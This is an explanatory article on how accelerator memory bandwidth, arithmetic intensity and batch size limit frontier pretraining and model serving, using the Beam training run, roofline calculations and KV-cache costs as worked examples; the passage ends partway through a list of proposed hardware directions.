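# Hardware bottlenecks and the division of compute between AI safety research and capability training

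## How chips compute, move data and reuse it

Large AI models run on accelerators, chips that specialise in the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). The capacity of these chips is called "compute". A laboratory that develops frontier models, the most capable of their day, has to divide a limited amount of compute among capability research, safety research and answering customers' questions with finished models. Capability research consists of experiments and training runs aimed at stronger models, while safety research aims to make models less likely to cause harm. Definitions of the two kinds of research vary, so any published share of compute depends on the definitions its author used.

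The amount of work a chip does in an hour also varies greatly with the job. Accelerators do arithmetic much faster than they can fetch numbers from memory. A job that does few operations with each number it fetches therefore leaves most of the arithmetic circuits idle, yet costs nearly as much per hour as one that keeps them busy. Whether hardware limits constrain safety research more than capability research depends partly on how much computation each kind of job does with the data it loads.

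### From memory to the matrix units

A neural network stores what it has learned in weights, numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. A big model has hundreds of billions of weights, arranged in large matrices. They are kept in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies beside the processor. Before a weight can be used in a calculation, it has to be moved from HBM into a much smaller memory on the processor, and from there into a matrix unit, a block of circuits that multiplies and adds whole tiles of numbers at a time. The results go back the same way. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a TPU as a core for matrix multiplication attached to a stack of fast memory. GPUs have the same basic design, but their parts have different names.

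Fetching data from off-chip memory uses roughly a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from on-chip memory, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field. But on-chip memory is small. Google's newest training chip, the TPU 8t, has 128 megabytes of it and 216 gigabytes of HBM, about 1,700 times as much, according to Tom's Hardware. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that Cerebras and Groq tried filling very large chips with on-chip memory alone, but language models soon became too large for these chips, and both companies had to add external memory. Processors therefore load large matrices in pieces, and load some pieces more than once.

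When a model is too large for one chip, several chips share it and exchange partial results over links that are slower than HBM. For the H100, a GPU that many of the calculations below use, NVIDIA lists 900 gigabytes a second between GPUs and 3.35 terabytes a second between each GPU and its own HBM.

### The roofline rule

Arithmetic intensity is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), meaning single additions or multiplications, that a job does for each byte it moves. It measures data reuse, in the sense of how many operations use each loaded byte, not how many times a model trains on the same text. A dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the products, has an intensity of about one half for long lists of 16-bit numbers, because each pair takes four bytes to load and is used in only one multiplication and one addition.

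Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, turned this ratio into a rule for predicting the best speed a program can reach:

attainable FLOPs per second = the smaller of (peak arithmetic) and (memory bandwidth × intensity)

On a graph of speed against intensity, the rule looks like a roofline, hence the name: a slope rises until it meets a flat line. Jobs under the slope are memory-bound and don't speed up with faster arithmetic, while jobs under the flat line are compute-bound and don't speed up with extra bandwidth. The lines meet at the lowest intensity at which the chip can reach full speed. Williams and colleagues preferred the term "operational intensity" and counted only traffic between the on-chip caches and main memory. Writers on AI chips now mostly say "arithmetic intensity" and count the same traffic.

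The rule gives an upper limit on performance, and real programs fall short of it. *All About Rooflines*, in How To Scale Your Model, estimates a job's running time from the time the arithmetic would take alone and the time the data movement would take alone. The job takes as long as the longer of the two if they overlap perfectly, and as long as their sum if they don't overlap at all. The sum is at most twice the longer time, so imperfect overlap can throw the estimate off by no more than a factor of two.

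NVIDIA's specification lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion floating-point operations (FLOPs) a second in the 16-bit format common in AI, but that figure assumes matrices with a regular pattern of zeros that the chip can skip. For ordinary matrices, the peak is half that, about 989 trillion. The chip's memory can move 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so a job needs about 295 FLOPs per byte (989 ÷ 3.35) to keep an H100 fully busy.

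### One matrix and many tokens

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token inside the model as a list of numbers. Most of the work consists of multiplying such lists by weight matrices. Take a matrix with d rows and d columns, and apply it to B tokens at once. Each token needs d² multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole job takes 2Bd² FLOPs. In 2-byte numbers the matrix occupies 2d² bytes. The tokens going in take 2Bd bytes and the results coming out take another 2Bd, which hardly matters while B is far below d. The intensity is then

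2Bd² / 2d² = B

The chip loads the matrix once however many tokens there are, so every extra token adds operations without adding many bytes. With d at 8,192, a plausible width for a large model, the H100's figures give these ideal times:

| Tokens at once (B) | Time for arithmetic | Time to move data | Best possible share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 µs | 40 µs | 0.3% |
| 32 | 4.3 µs | 40 µs | 11% |
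| 318 | 43 µs | 43 µs | 100% |
| 4,096 | 556 µs | 80 µs | 100% |

Processing 32 tokens takes practically as long as processing one. Extra tokens add little time until the break-even point of 318 tokens, beyond which doubling the number of tokens roughly doubles the time. The break-even point would be 295 if the tokens' own bytes were negligible.

All this depends on the tokens sharing the matrix. *All About Rooflines* works through the opposite case, in which every item in the batch has its own matrix. Bytes then grow as fast as operations, so the intensity stays at about 2 (in 1-byte numbers) and increasing the batch size does not help. This happens in practice when a model serves many users, because it keeps a separate store of earlier tokens, called the KV cache, for each conversation.

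A similar calculation applies to the links between chips. The same chapter splits a multiplication across two TPUs, each of which does half the arithmetic and sends its partial result to the other. Each chip does 197 trillion operations a second and can send 45 billion bytes a second. The arithmetic takes longer than the sending only if the matrix dimension being split exceeds 8,755. Batch size doesn't affect this threshold, because adding tokens increases the arithmetic and the data sent in the same proportion. A batch large enough to keep one chip busy can therefore still leave two chips waiting for data.

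### How the balance has moved

Arithmetic has usually been easier to add to a chip than bandwidth. Williams and colleagues compared two generations of AMD's Opteron server processor. The newer one had twice the cores and twice the arithmetic per core, but the same memory channels because it fitted the same socket. The intensity needed for full speed rose from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte. Ma and Patterson report the same trend in NVIDIA's GPUs, whose 64-bit arithmetic grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while their bandwidth grew 17-fold. They expect the gap to keep growing.

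Language models don't need 64-bit numbers, though, and the trend in that format has since reversed. NVIDIA's figures work out to 20 native 64-bit operations per byte for the H100 and 1.7 for Rubin, the newest generation. The formats that matter for AI have 16, 8 or 4 bits. With shorter numbers, a chip can do more operations per second and each weight takes fewer bytes to move. A fair comparison has to account for both effects, and the simplest way is to calculate how many tokens must share a matrix before the chip is fully busy.

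The figures for such a comparison come from several NVIDIA pages. The data sheet for the DGX B200 from NVIDIA (2026) gives 64 terabytes a second for eight GPUs of the Blackwell generation, or 8 each, and NVIDIA's page on the HGX platform gives their 16-bit speed. For Rubin, NVIDIA's page on the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 such GPUs, lists both. Without the allowance for zeros, they come to this:

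| GPU | Memory | Bandwidth | 16-bit peak (trillion FLOPs a second) | Break-even tokens, 16-bit | Break-even tokens, 8-bit | Break-even tokens, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 989 | 295 | 295 | – |
| B200 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 2,250 | 281 | 281 | 281 |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 4,000 | 208 | 456 | 456 |

The amount of reuse a chip needs to stay busy barely changed from the H100 to the B200. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, observed the same when Blackwell was new, after accounting for the number of bits. Rubin is easier to keep busy than either predecessor in 16-bit numbers. In 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, where NVIDIA put most of the new arithmetic, a job needs over 60 percent more tokens per loaded matrix than on a B200. The widening gap that Ma and Patterson describe therefore appears in 8-bit and 4-bit work but not in 16-bit work. However,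 16-bit jobs are limited to 4,000 trillion operations a second, compared with the 35,000 trillion that Rubin offers for training in 4-bit numbers.

A halfway option is to store the weights in 8 bits but do the arithmetic in 16, which halves the bytes and leaves the peak arithmetic rate unchanged. *All About Rooflines* shows that this lowers the break-even point on an older TPU from 240 tokens to 120.

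Bandwidth has also been the least settled of Rubin's specifications. According to SemiAnalysis, NVIDIA advertised 13 terabytes a second in 2025, then asked memory makers for much faster parts and aimed for 22. SemiAnalysis reported that the makers were struggling and expected a figure closer to 20. NVIDIA's preliminary specification listed 22, but its current page lists 19.2. The drop from 22 to 19.2 alone raises the 8-bit break-even point from 398 tokens to 456.

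Google has started to design chips for different intensities, with the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for serving models. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) argue in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that new hardware must do more than add FLOPs. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still marked both chips "coming soon" in August 2026. Based on figures in Tom's Hardware, the TPU 8t breaks even at about 483 tokens in 4-bit numbers and the TPU 8i at about 294.

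### Training, prefill and decode

Training sets a model's weights. The model predicts the next token across a large amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the errors. Training processes a huge number of tokens at once. In an example from *All About Rooflines*, 128 GPUs process 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens each. That is 16,000 tokens per chip, about fifty times what an H100 needs.

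A trained model works in two phases. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once, so all the prompt's tokens share each load of the weights, and the phase is often compute-bound, as in training. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and each new token needs another pass through the weights. For a single user, B is 1, as in the top row of the first table. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a software tool that models machine-learning hardware, simulated this case with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (parameters are roughly the same as weights) answering one user on one GPU. Increasing bandwidth by 10 percent cut the time per token by 8.8 percent, while increasing peak arithmetic by 10 percent made no difference. The roofline rule is built into the tool, so this result illustrates the rule but doesn't independently test it. Companies and others who serve models reduce this problem by batching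 many users together.

Activations are the numbers a model computes while turning an input into an output, unlike the weights, which it keeps. Researchers who study a model's internals read its activations, and may have to move or store a great many of them.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that a job achieves. Austin and colleagues put the practical ceiling at 80 to 85 percent of the claimed peak for the H100 and B200, and nearer 95 percent for TPUs. Slow memory can lower utilisation further, and so can a poor fit between the model's dimensions and the chip. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* gives the example of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, one part of which works in blocks 64 numbers wide. Recent TPUs run best on multiples of 256, so the model leaves part of their matrix units unused even when its data arrives fast enough.

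### Three different shortages

The word "compute" covers at least three things that can run out separately: arithmetic, memory capacity and memory bandwidth. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model in 2-byte numbers fill 140 gigabytes. One H100 has a memory capacity of only 80 gigabytes, so a researcher needs a second chip before doing any work with the model. To give a user a new token every 50 milliseconds, the system has to read all 140 gigabytes in that time. This takes 2.8 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, 1.4 times what an A100, the GPU before the H100, can deliver. The arithmetic for the token comes to about 140 billion FLOPs, which a single H100 could do in 0.14 milliseconds.

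Memory with more capacity does not necessarily have more bandwidth. In Ma and Patterson's comparison, a standard DDR5 server memory module holds 64 gigabytes and delivers 51 gigabytes a second, while a stack of the latest HBM holds 48 gigabytes and delivers 1,638. The module would be adequate for data that a job seldom uses, but far too slow for weights that the job rereads for every token. HBM's price per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth rose by about 35 percent between 2023 and 2025, while older server memory became cheaper. The supply of HBM, and of the packaging that joins it to the processor, has also repeatedly limited how many accelerators the industry can make, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*.

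How a laboratory divides its compute depends on whether it is measured in chip-hours or in FLOPs done. Suppose that two teams each have 1,000 H100s for a month. One trains a model at 40 percent utilisation, and the other runs a memory-bound experiment at 2 percent. Each team has half the chip-hours, but the second does less than 5 percent of the total FLOPs. Spending is roughly proportional to chip-hours, because an idle matrix unit costs nearly as much to own as a busy one.

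## A frontier pretraining run

Pretraining, the long first phase of training, suits accelerators because a developer can process millions of tokens with the same weights before changing them. Leading laboratories publish little about their runs, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in detail. Reflection AI, a company that releases the weights of its models, trained Beam on 6,144 of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs for 21.9 days. The largest run known to the research group Epoch AI when it published *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* used about 15 times as much arithmetic, but every large run repeats the same steps.

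Beam is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only eight of them. The model has 501.3 billion parameters, of which each token uses 23.4 billion.

### One training step

In its first 3,547 steps, the run processed 178.53 billion tokens. That is 50.3 million per step, or 8,192 per GPU in each step. At the run's steady speed, a step takes about 2.4 seconds.

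A step begins with the forward pass. The tokens go through the layers in order, the model predicts what follows each token, and a number called the loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Each parameter a token uses requires one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes 2 FLOPs per parameter per token.

The backward pass then runs from the last layer to the first and computes gradients, which show how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) show in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that this takes twice as much compute as the forward pass, because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass leads to two of the same size in the backward pass. One computes the gradients of the weights, and the other computes the gradients of the layer's inputs, which the layer before it needs. That adds 4 FLOPs, for a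 total of 6.

Many copies of the model train in parallel on different tokens, so the GPUs must add up their gradients before updating the weights. In Beam's run, each GPU receives the summed gradients for its own slice of the parameters. An optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, updates that slice, and the GPU sends the new weights to the others. Reflection overlaps most of this traffic with computation by sending gradients during the backward pass and collecting new weights during the next forward pass.

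### The cost formula, checked

Multiplying by the number of tokens gives the usual estimate of a run's arithmetic:

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

For Beam, with 23.8 trillion tokens, this comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Dividing by what a chip really achieves gives the cost in chip-hours:

chip-hours ≈ training FLOPs ÷ (peak FLOPs per second × utilisation × productive share of time × 3,600)

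Reflection puts the GB300's 16-bit peak at 2,250 trillion FLOPs a second and its average utilisation at 18 percent. It counts 77 percent of the time as productive, meaning spent on steps that made it into the final model. With these figures, the formula predicts 2.98 million chip-hours. The actual total was 3.23 million for the full 21.9 days, or 2.98 million excluding the 1.7 days when the cluster did other work.

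Reflection used the same 6-FLOP rule to calculate its utilisation, so this match shows that the published figures are consistent, but not that the rule is right. A Swiss public project provides a better check. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model without experts, in which every token uses all the parameters. The paper reports 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, while the rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴. The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which Reflection estimates at about 2 percent of Beam's total.

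| | Beam | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 6,144 GB300 | up to 4,096 GH200 |
| Parameters used per token | 23.4 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 23.8 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Tokens per step | 50.3 million | 8.4 million, later 16.8 million |
| Tokens per chip per step | 8,192 | 4,096 |
| FLOPs by the 6-FLOP rule | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Chip-hours | 3.2 million | about 6 million, before failures and downtime |
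| Share of 16-bit peak | 21% steady, 18% average | about 31% |

### High reuse, modest utilisation

Experts reduce the number of tokens that share each load of a weight matrix, since each expert sees only 8 of every 256 tokens, or one in 32, when the load is even. By the end of the run, Beam's busiest experts had only 4 percent more than an even share. If the 64 GPUs Reflection uses in a rack hold one copy of the model between them, each expert gets about 16,000 of the 524,288 tokens they process per step. That is far more than the 281 tokens that a B200, which has the same 16-bit peak as the GB300, needs to keep its arithmetic units busy.

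Yet Beam reached only 21 percent of peak. Models without experts have often done better. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reports 44 to 52 percent on A100s, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100s. In a mixture-of-experts model, tokens must travel to the GPUs that hold their experts and back at almost every layer. Smaller operations between the matrix multiplications also slow training. One of Beam's normalisation routines occupied so much of each GPU that it left no room for the communication software, and replacing it shortened every step by 10 percent.

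Beam needs a third as much arithmetic per token as Apertus, so Reflection could use less chip time per token even at lower utilisation. Utilisation can also look worse than it is when chips can't reach their published peak. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on the successor model, points out that a power cap keeps the Swiss supercomputer's chips from ever reaching theirs.

### What still limits the run

Memory capacity is one constraint. Before counting gradients and activations, Beam's training stores 14 bytes per parameter: a 2-byte weight used for most of the arithmetic, a 4-byte master copy, and the optimiser's two running averages of past gradients, at 4 bytes each. All 501.3 billion parameters have to be stored, including those not used for a given token, so the total is about 7 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 39 B200s. Reflection therefore splits the optimiser's data among the GPUs instead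 of giving every copy of the model its own.

Traffic between chips is another bottleneck. Each GB300 can receive about 900 gigabytes a second within a rack over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, but only 50 between racks. Reflection therefore splits layers and experts only among GPUs in the same rack, and uses the slower links for other traffic such as the gradient exchange. If each rack holds one copy of the model, every GPU has to receive about 31 gigabytes of gradients and new weights per step in 2-byte numbers. This takes 0.6 seconds of the 2.4-second step, which is tolerable as long as the GPUs have enough arithmetic to do during the transfer.

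Some runs also divide the model by depth, so that one group of chips handles the first layers and passes its results to the next group. The later groups wait at the start of each step, and the earlier ones wait at the end. Developers shorten the wait by cutting the batch into m smaller pieces that follow one another through the p groups. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give the idle share as

(p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + m)

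With eight groups of chips, the chips are idle 47 percent of the time if the batch is split into eight pieces and 10 percent if it is split into 64. But the chips have to reload the weights for every piece, so with smaller pieces they do less work per load. A newer schedule fills the idle time by postponing the calculation of the weight gradients, which no other group is waiting for, but it needs about twice as much memory.

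Beam's run recovered from 103 interruptions, roughly one every five hours. The median time to resume training was 9.7 minutes, but the median time to get back to 90 percent of normal speed was 34 minutes, and in 19 cases the run crashed again before it had fully recovered. Reflection saved its fixes for a planned restart before the last fifth of the steps, which raised the productive share of time from 73 to 92 percent. It also keeps eight of the 72 GPUs in each rack as spares, which do lower-priority work until they are needed.

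### Critical batch size

Large batches keep chips busy, and even larger ones can let a developer use more chips and finish sooner, but eventually the model learns little from the extra tokens. Each batch gives an estimate of the best direction in which to move the weights. Doubling a small batch makes that estimate much less noisy, but once it is accurate enough, more tokens hardly improve it. The batch size at which returns start to fall off quickly is called the critical batch size.

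Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a simple approximation, in which a step with batch size b achieves this fraction of the most progress any single step could make:

1 ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ b)

Doubling the batch size doubles the compute per step. At a tenth of the critical batch size, it yields 83 percent more progress per step, close to the ideal of 100 percent. At the critical size, it yields 33 percent more. *Power Lines* (2025) defines the critical size as the minimum number of tokens needed to reach a target loss, divided by the minimum number of steps needed to reach it.

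The critical batch size grows during training. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured it directly in models of 1 and 7 billion parameters and found similar growth in both. By starting with a small batch and enlarging it as the critical size rose, they trained the smaller model to a slightly better loss than the original run in 43 percent fewer steps. The developers of Apertus similarly doubled the batch size and the number of GPUs together after 4.4 trillion tokens, so the work per GPU stayed the same.

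The critical batch size grows mostly with the number of training tokens and little with model size, according to work that *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reviews. *Power Lines* cites a fit from a 302-million-parameter model, in which the critical batch size is 22.91 times the number of training tokens raised to the power 0.47. For Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens, that gives 44 million tokens. Epoch AI quotes a version with a smaller constant, which gives 34 million. Beam's batch of 50 million tokens is above both estimates, which suggests that Reflection had little room left to enlarge it, though a fit from such a small model is weak evidence about a run of this size.

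Once the batch stops growing, extra chips only divide the same work into smaller pieces. If Beam used twice as many GPUs, each would get 4,096 tokens per step and finish its arithmetic in half the time, but would still have to receive the same 31 gigabytes. With four times as many, arithmetic and exchange would each take about 0.6 seconds, and any further chips would mostly wait for data. Each time a GPU loaded the weights, it would also use them for fewer tokens. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested this by keeping the batch at 16.8 million tokens while going from 32 GPUs to 4,096, and got 80 percent of the ideal speed-up. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) reports about 90 percent on Aurora, an American supercomputer with Intel chips, when going from 384 to 12,288 processors.

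### A forecast from 2024

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled three-month training runs on H100-class hardware, with batches that grow as models improve. They concluded that data movement would start to cut utilisation seriously at around 10²⁸ FLOPs, about 100 times the largest run at the time and about three years away at the growth rate then. They put the absolute limit at around 10³¹ FLOPs. Epoch AI's account of the same work gives the two figures as 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³¹.

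Latency, the minimum delay of a message however short it is, sets the upper limit. In Epoch AI's example, a model has 120 layers, each layer needs four rounds of messages per step, and each round takes 9 microseconds. Each step therefore takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, which allows about 1.8 billion steps in three months. With 4 million tokens per step and the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible model has around 400 trillion parameters and takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOPs to train. More chips wouldn't help, because the steps have to happen one after another.

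Developers have also made training runs longer. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects frontier runs to reach about nine months around 2027, and sees economic reasons not to go much beyond that. After that, growth in compute would have to come from more or faster chips.

Two of the forecast's inputs, batch size and the links between GPUs, have changed since 2024. Beam's batch is 12 times the size of the one in the latency example, and the permitted model size rises in proportion. Epoch AI calculated that if batches could follow the steeper growth law it quotes, utilisation would stay high up to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOPs. GPT-4's developers connected GPUs over NVLink in groups of eight, while Beam's racks connect 72. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected this kind of hardware to help, and estimated that fast links between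 servers could keep training efficient up to about 10³⁰ FLOPs.

Newer systems seem to use a larger share of each chip's peak speed. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 trillion FLOPs a second per H100 when training DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese mixture-of-experts model, and 1,233 trillion per GB300. That is a 3.4-fold gain, while peak arithmetic speed rose only 2.3-fold. But the tests forced an even load on the experts, and the software improved along with the hardware, so the links can't account for all of the gain. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) warns against comparing such figures across different models, batches and software. Neither Beam nor Apertus tests the forecast itself, since 10²⁸ FLOPs is about 3,000 times the compute of the Beam run and 1,500 times that of the Apertus run.

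### Why experiments get less from each chip

Before the final run, Reflection tested each proposed change on a series of smaller models, with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. Small models have narrow matrices, which limit data reuse however large the batch is. As the batch grows, the token data moving in and out eventually takes up more bytes than the matrix itself, and for a matrix of width d in 16-bit numbers, arithmetic intensity levels off at d/2 FLOPs per byte. A matrix 512 wide therefore cannot exceed 256 FLOPs per byte, below the 295 an H100 needs.

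*Neurograf v1* (2026) shows the effect in a family of Romanian language models trained on four H100s. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, processed 664,000 tokens a second, which by the 6-FLOP rule is only about 16 percent of peak. The mid-sized models came close to 50 percent, but utilisation fell for the largest, which has 6 billion parameters.

Much of the loss is unrelated to matrices. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point to waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging. They infer this from how research works and don't measure the gap, but Beam's run makes their explanation plausible. An experiment that needed 34 minutes to get up to speed, as Beam did after a typical restart, would lose much of a two-hour slot. Reflection's scheduler also stops or moves low-priority jobs when a more important one needs their chips.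 And engineers have more reason to tune a big run, where shortening every step by 10 percent saves hundreds of thousands of chip-hours.

The amount of computation a budget buys depends on utilisation. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and lower values for reinforcement learning. On H100-class chips at $2 an hour, a million dollars buys about 6.2 × 10²³ FLOPs at 35 percent utilisation and 2.7 × 10²³ at 15 percent.

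Safety research can also use hardware efficiently. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered the pretraining data of open-weight models to make their safeguards harder to remove. Its training run took about 15,600 chip-hours and averaged 56 percent of peak on H100s, far above Beam's figure. Filtering changes the training text, but the batches and matrices can stay as large as in any other pretraining run.

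## Serving a model one token at a time

Decode does far less arithmetic with each loaded weight than pretraining does. When an H100 runs a dense model (one without experts) with 70 billion 1-byte parameters for a single user, it has to read all 70 gigabytes of weights for each token, and it can't start the next token until it has finished the current one. At 3.35 terabytes a second, the reading takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes at most 0.14 milliseconds, so the units that do it are busy less than 1 percent of the time. The user gets about 48 tokens a second. A 500-token answer takes over ten seconds and requires reading 35 terabytes of weights.

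### What users can share

A company with many users can generate one token for each of them in the same step, so they all share one read of the weights. Keeping an H100 fully busy this way takes about 295 users, because each conversation supplies only one token at a time.

Batches of that size are hard to fill. *All About Transformer Inference*, from How To Scale Your Model, notes that an older TPU needs a batch of 240 tokens, which means 240 people waiting for answers at once, each with their own KV cache. Few services manage this outside bulk jobs, where delays are acceptable.

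The KV cache exists because a model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, in an operation called attention. For every earlier token, each layer keeps two lists of numbers, a key and a value, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Attention runs in several parallel "heads", and the cache grows with the number of heads that have their own keys and values:

cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

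A 70-billion-parameter model might have 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of size 128. With 2-byte numbers, its key-value cache takes about 0.33 megabytes per token. A context of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, takes 33 gigabytes. The chip rereads all of it for every new token, and can reuse the data for another user only if both prompts begin with the same text.

How To Scale Your Model gives the arithmetic intensity of attention, in 2-byte numbers, as

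S × T ÷ (S + T)

where S is the number of tokens in the context and T the number of new tokens the model processes at once. In prefill, S and T are equal, so the intensity is half the prompt length and grows with it. In decode, T is 1 and the intensity is about 1 FLOP per byte, whatever the batch size. Models in which several query heads share one key-value head do better. If eight share each one, the intensity rises to about 8, still far below the 295 that an H100 needs.

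The time for a decode step is then the sum of two parts:

step time = (users × cache per user ÷ bandwidth) + the larger of (2 × users × parameters ÷ peak arithmetic) and (weight bytes ÷ bandwidth)

After loading the example model, a single H100 would have only 10 gigabytes left for caches, enough for about 30,000 tokens in total. The table's figures are therefore for eight H100s with a combined 640 gigabytes of memory, and they exclude the time the GPUs spend exchanging results.

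| Users | Step time, 4,000-token contexts | Tokens per second, all users | Step time, 100,000-token contexts | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 ms | 376 | 3.8 ms | 261 |
| 8 | 3.0 ms | 2,660 | 12.4 ms | 646 |
| 16 | 3.4 ms | 4,710 | 22.2 ms | 722 |
| 64 | 5.7 ms | 11,100 | does not fit | – |
| 256 | 15.1 ms | 16,900 | does not fit | – |

With short contexts, increasing the batch from one user to eight slows each user by 11 percent but produces seven times as many tokens. In *Serving Intelligence*, a talk about work at NVIDIA, Sankaralingam reaches a similar estimate with a more detailed model, in which responses that are 5 to 10 percent slower can be more than five times as efficient. With 100,000-token contexts, sixteen users together get less than three times the output of one. A seventeenth nearly fills the memory, while the arithmetic units are still more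 than 95 percent idle.

A model's design can relieve some of this. In the example from *How To Scale Your Model*, even with enough memory, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with 8,192-token contexts could produce at most 4.8 times as many tokens for 240 users as for one. With a cache a fifth of the size, it could produce up to 19 times as many. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the keys and values of all heads into one shorter list. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that this reduces the cache to 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 327 for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. A 100,000-token context then takes 7 gigabytes instead of 33 or 52.

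### Experts in decode

DeepSeek-V3 also saves memory traffic through its experts, because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. At one byte per parameter, the chips serving a single user read about 37 gigabytes per token rather than 671.

In a batch, much of the gain disappears. Each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, and different tokens mostly go to different ones. If the choices are even and independent, a batch of B tokens uses this share of the experts in a layer:

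1 − (31/32)^B

A batch of 32 tokens uses 64 percent of the experts, and a batch of 128 uses 98 percent. As the batch grows, the chips soon have to read nearly the whole model at every step, while each expert still processes few tokens. At a batch size of 32, each loaded expert processes fewer than two tokens on average. To give every expert 295 tokens, a service would need about 9,400 conversations in progress at once. Beam's experts, chosen in the same 8-of-256 proportion, got about 16,000 tokens each per training step. Sparse experts therefore greatly reduce data reuse in decode, though they reduce it little in pretraining.

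Experts must also be spread across many chips, so tokens have to travel between them. Zhao and colleagues calculate how fast DeepSeek-V3 could run if each chip held one expert, handled 32 tokens at a time and sent data over a 50-gigabyte-a-second network. Sending the tokens out and back takes 121 microseconds per layer. The system alternates between two half-batches, so that one computes while the other travels, which doubles the time per layer to 242 microseconds. Over 61 layers, that is 14.8 milliseconds per token, or at most 67 tokens a second for each user. Links as fast as those in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks would raise the limit to about 1,200 tokens a second, though Zhao and colleagues stress that they have not tested this figure. Both calculations assume that only the network limits speed.

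Dense and mixture-of-experts models use memory differently. Sankaralingam compares serving one user with a 4,000-token context to serving 32 users with 128,000 tokens each. Memory use rises from 64 to 704 gigabytes for Llama 3 70B, a dense model, and from 647 to 784 for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. Almost all of Llama's increase is KV cache. The totals imply that the cache stores 1-byte numbers, half the size of those in the example above. A laboratory that serves DeepSeek-V3 needs a lot of memory before the first user arrives, but relatively little more for each long conversation.

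### Long answers

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, and they generate all of those tokens during decode. *SLIM* (2026), a study of serving performance, measured the time a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model spent on prefill and decode. Prefill's share of that time became negligible as answers grew longer.

The cache also grows with every token the model writes, so the total cache data it reads rises with the square of the answer's length. Suppose sixteen users share the 70-billion-parameter model, and each is assigned one sixteenth of the weight reads. A 1,000-token answer moves 4.4 terabytes of weights and 0.16 terabytes of cache. A 100,000-token answer moves 438 terabytes of weights and 1,638 terabytes of cache. The second answer is 100 times as long but needs over 450 times as much memory traffic, most of it cache reads, which users can't share.

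### Ma and Patterson's four proposals

In the January 2026 article that the first section drew on, Ma and Patterson conclude that decode is limited by memory and by the delay of messages between chips, and that extra arithmetic would hardly help. Mixture-of-experts models and long contexts need more memory capacity and bandwidth. Chips also exchange small messages very often during decode, so the fixed delay of each message matters more than the bandwidth of the links. Among the trends they review, only diffusion models, which produce a whole output at once and then refine it, mainly need more arithmetic. They consider current accelerators a poor match for decode because these have high FLOP rates and links designed for bandwidth, and they recommend research in four directions.

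- **High bandwidth flash.** Manufacturers would stack flash memory in the way they now stack HBM. By Ma and Patterson's rough figures, a stack would hold 512 gigabytes instead of 48 and deliver the same 1,638 gigabytes a second. Reads would start much later, after microseconds rather than tens of nanoseconds, and repeated writing wears flash out. It could hold weights or a document collection that rarely changes, but not a KV cache.
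- **Processing near memory.** Small processors on separate dies beside the memory would shorten the path the data take and give two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt. Processors inside the memory die could reach five to ten times, but programmers would have to cut a model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that seldom interact.
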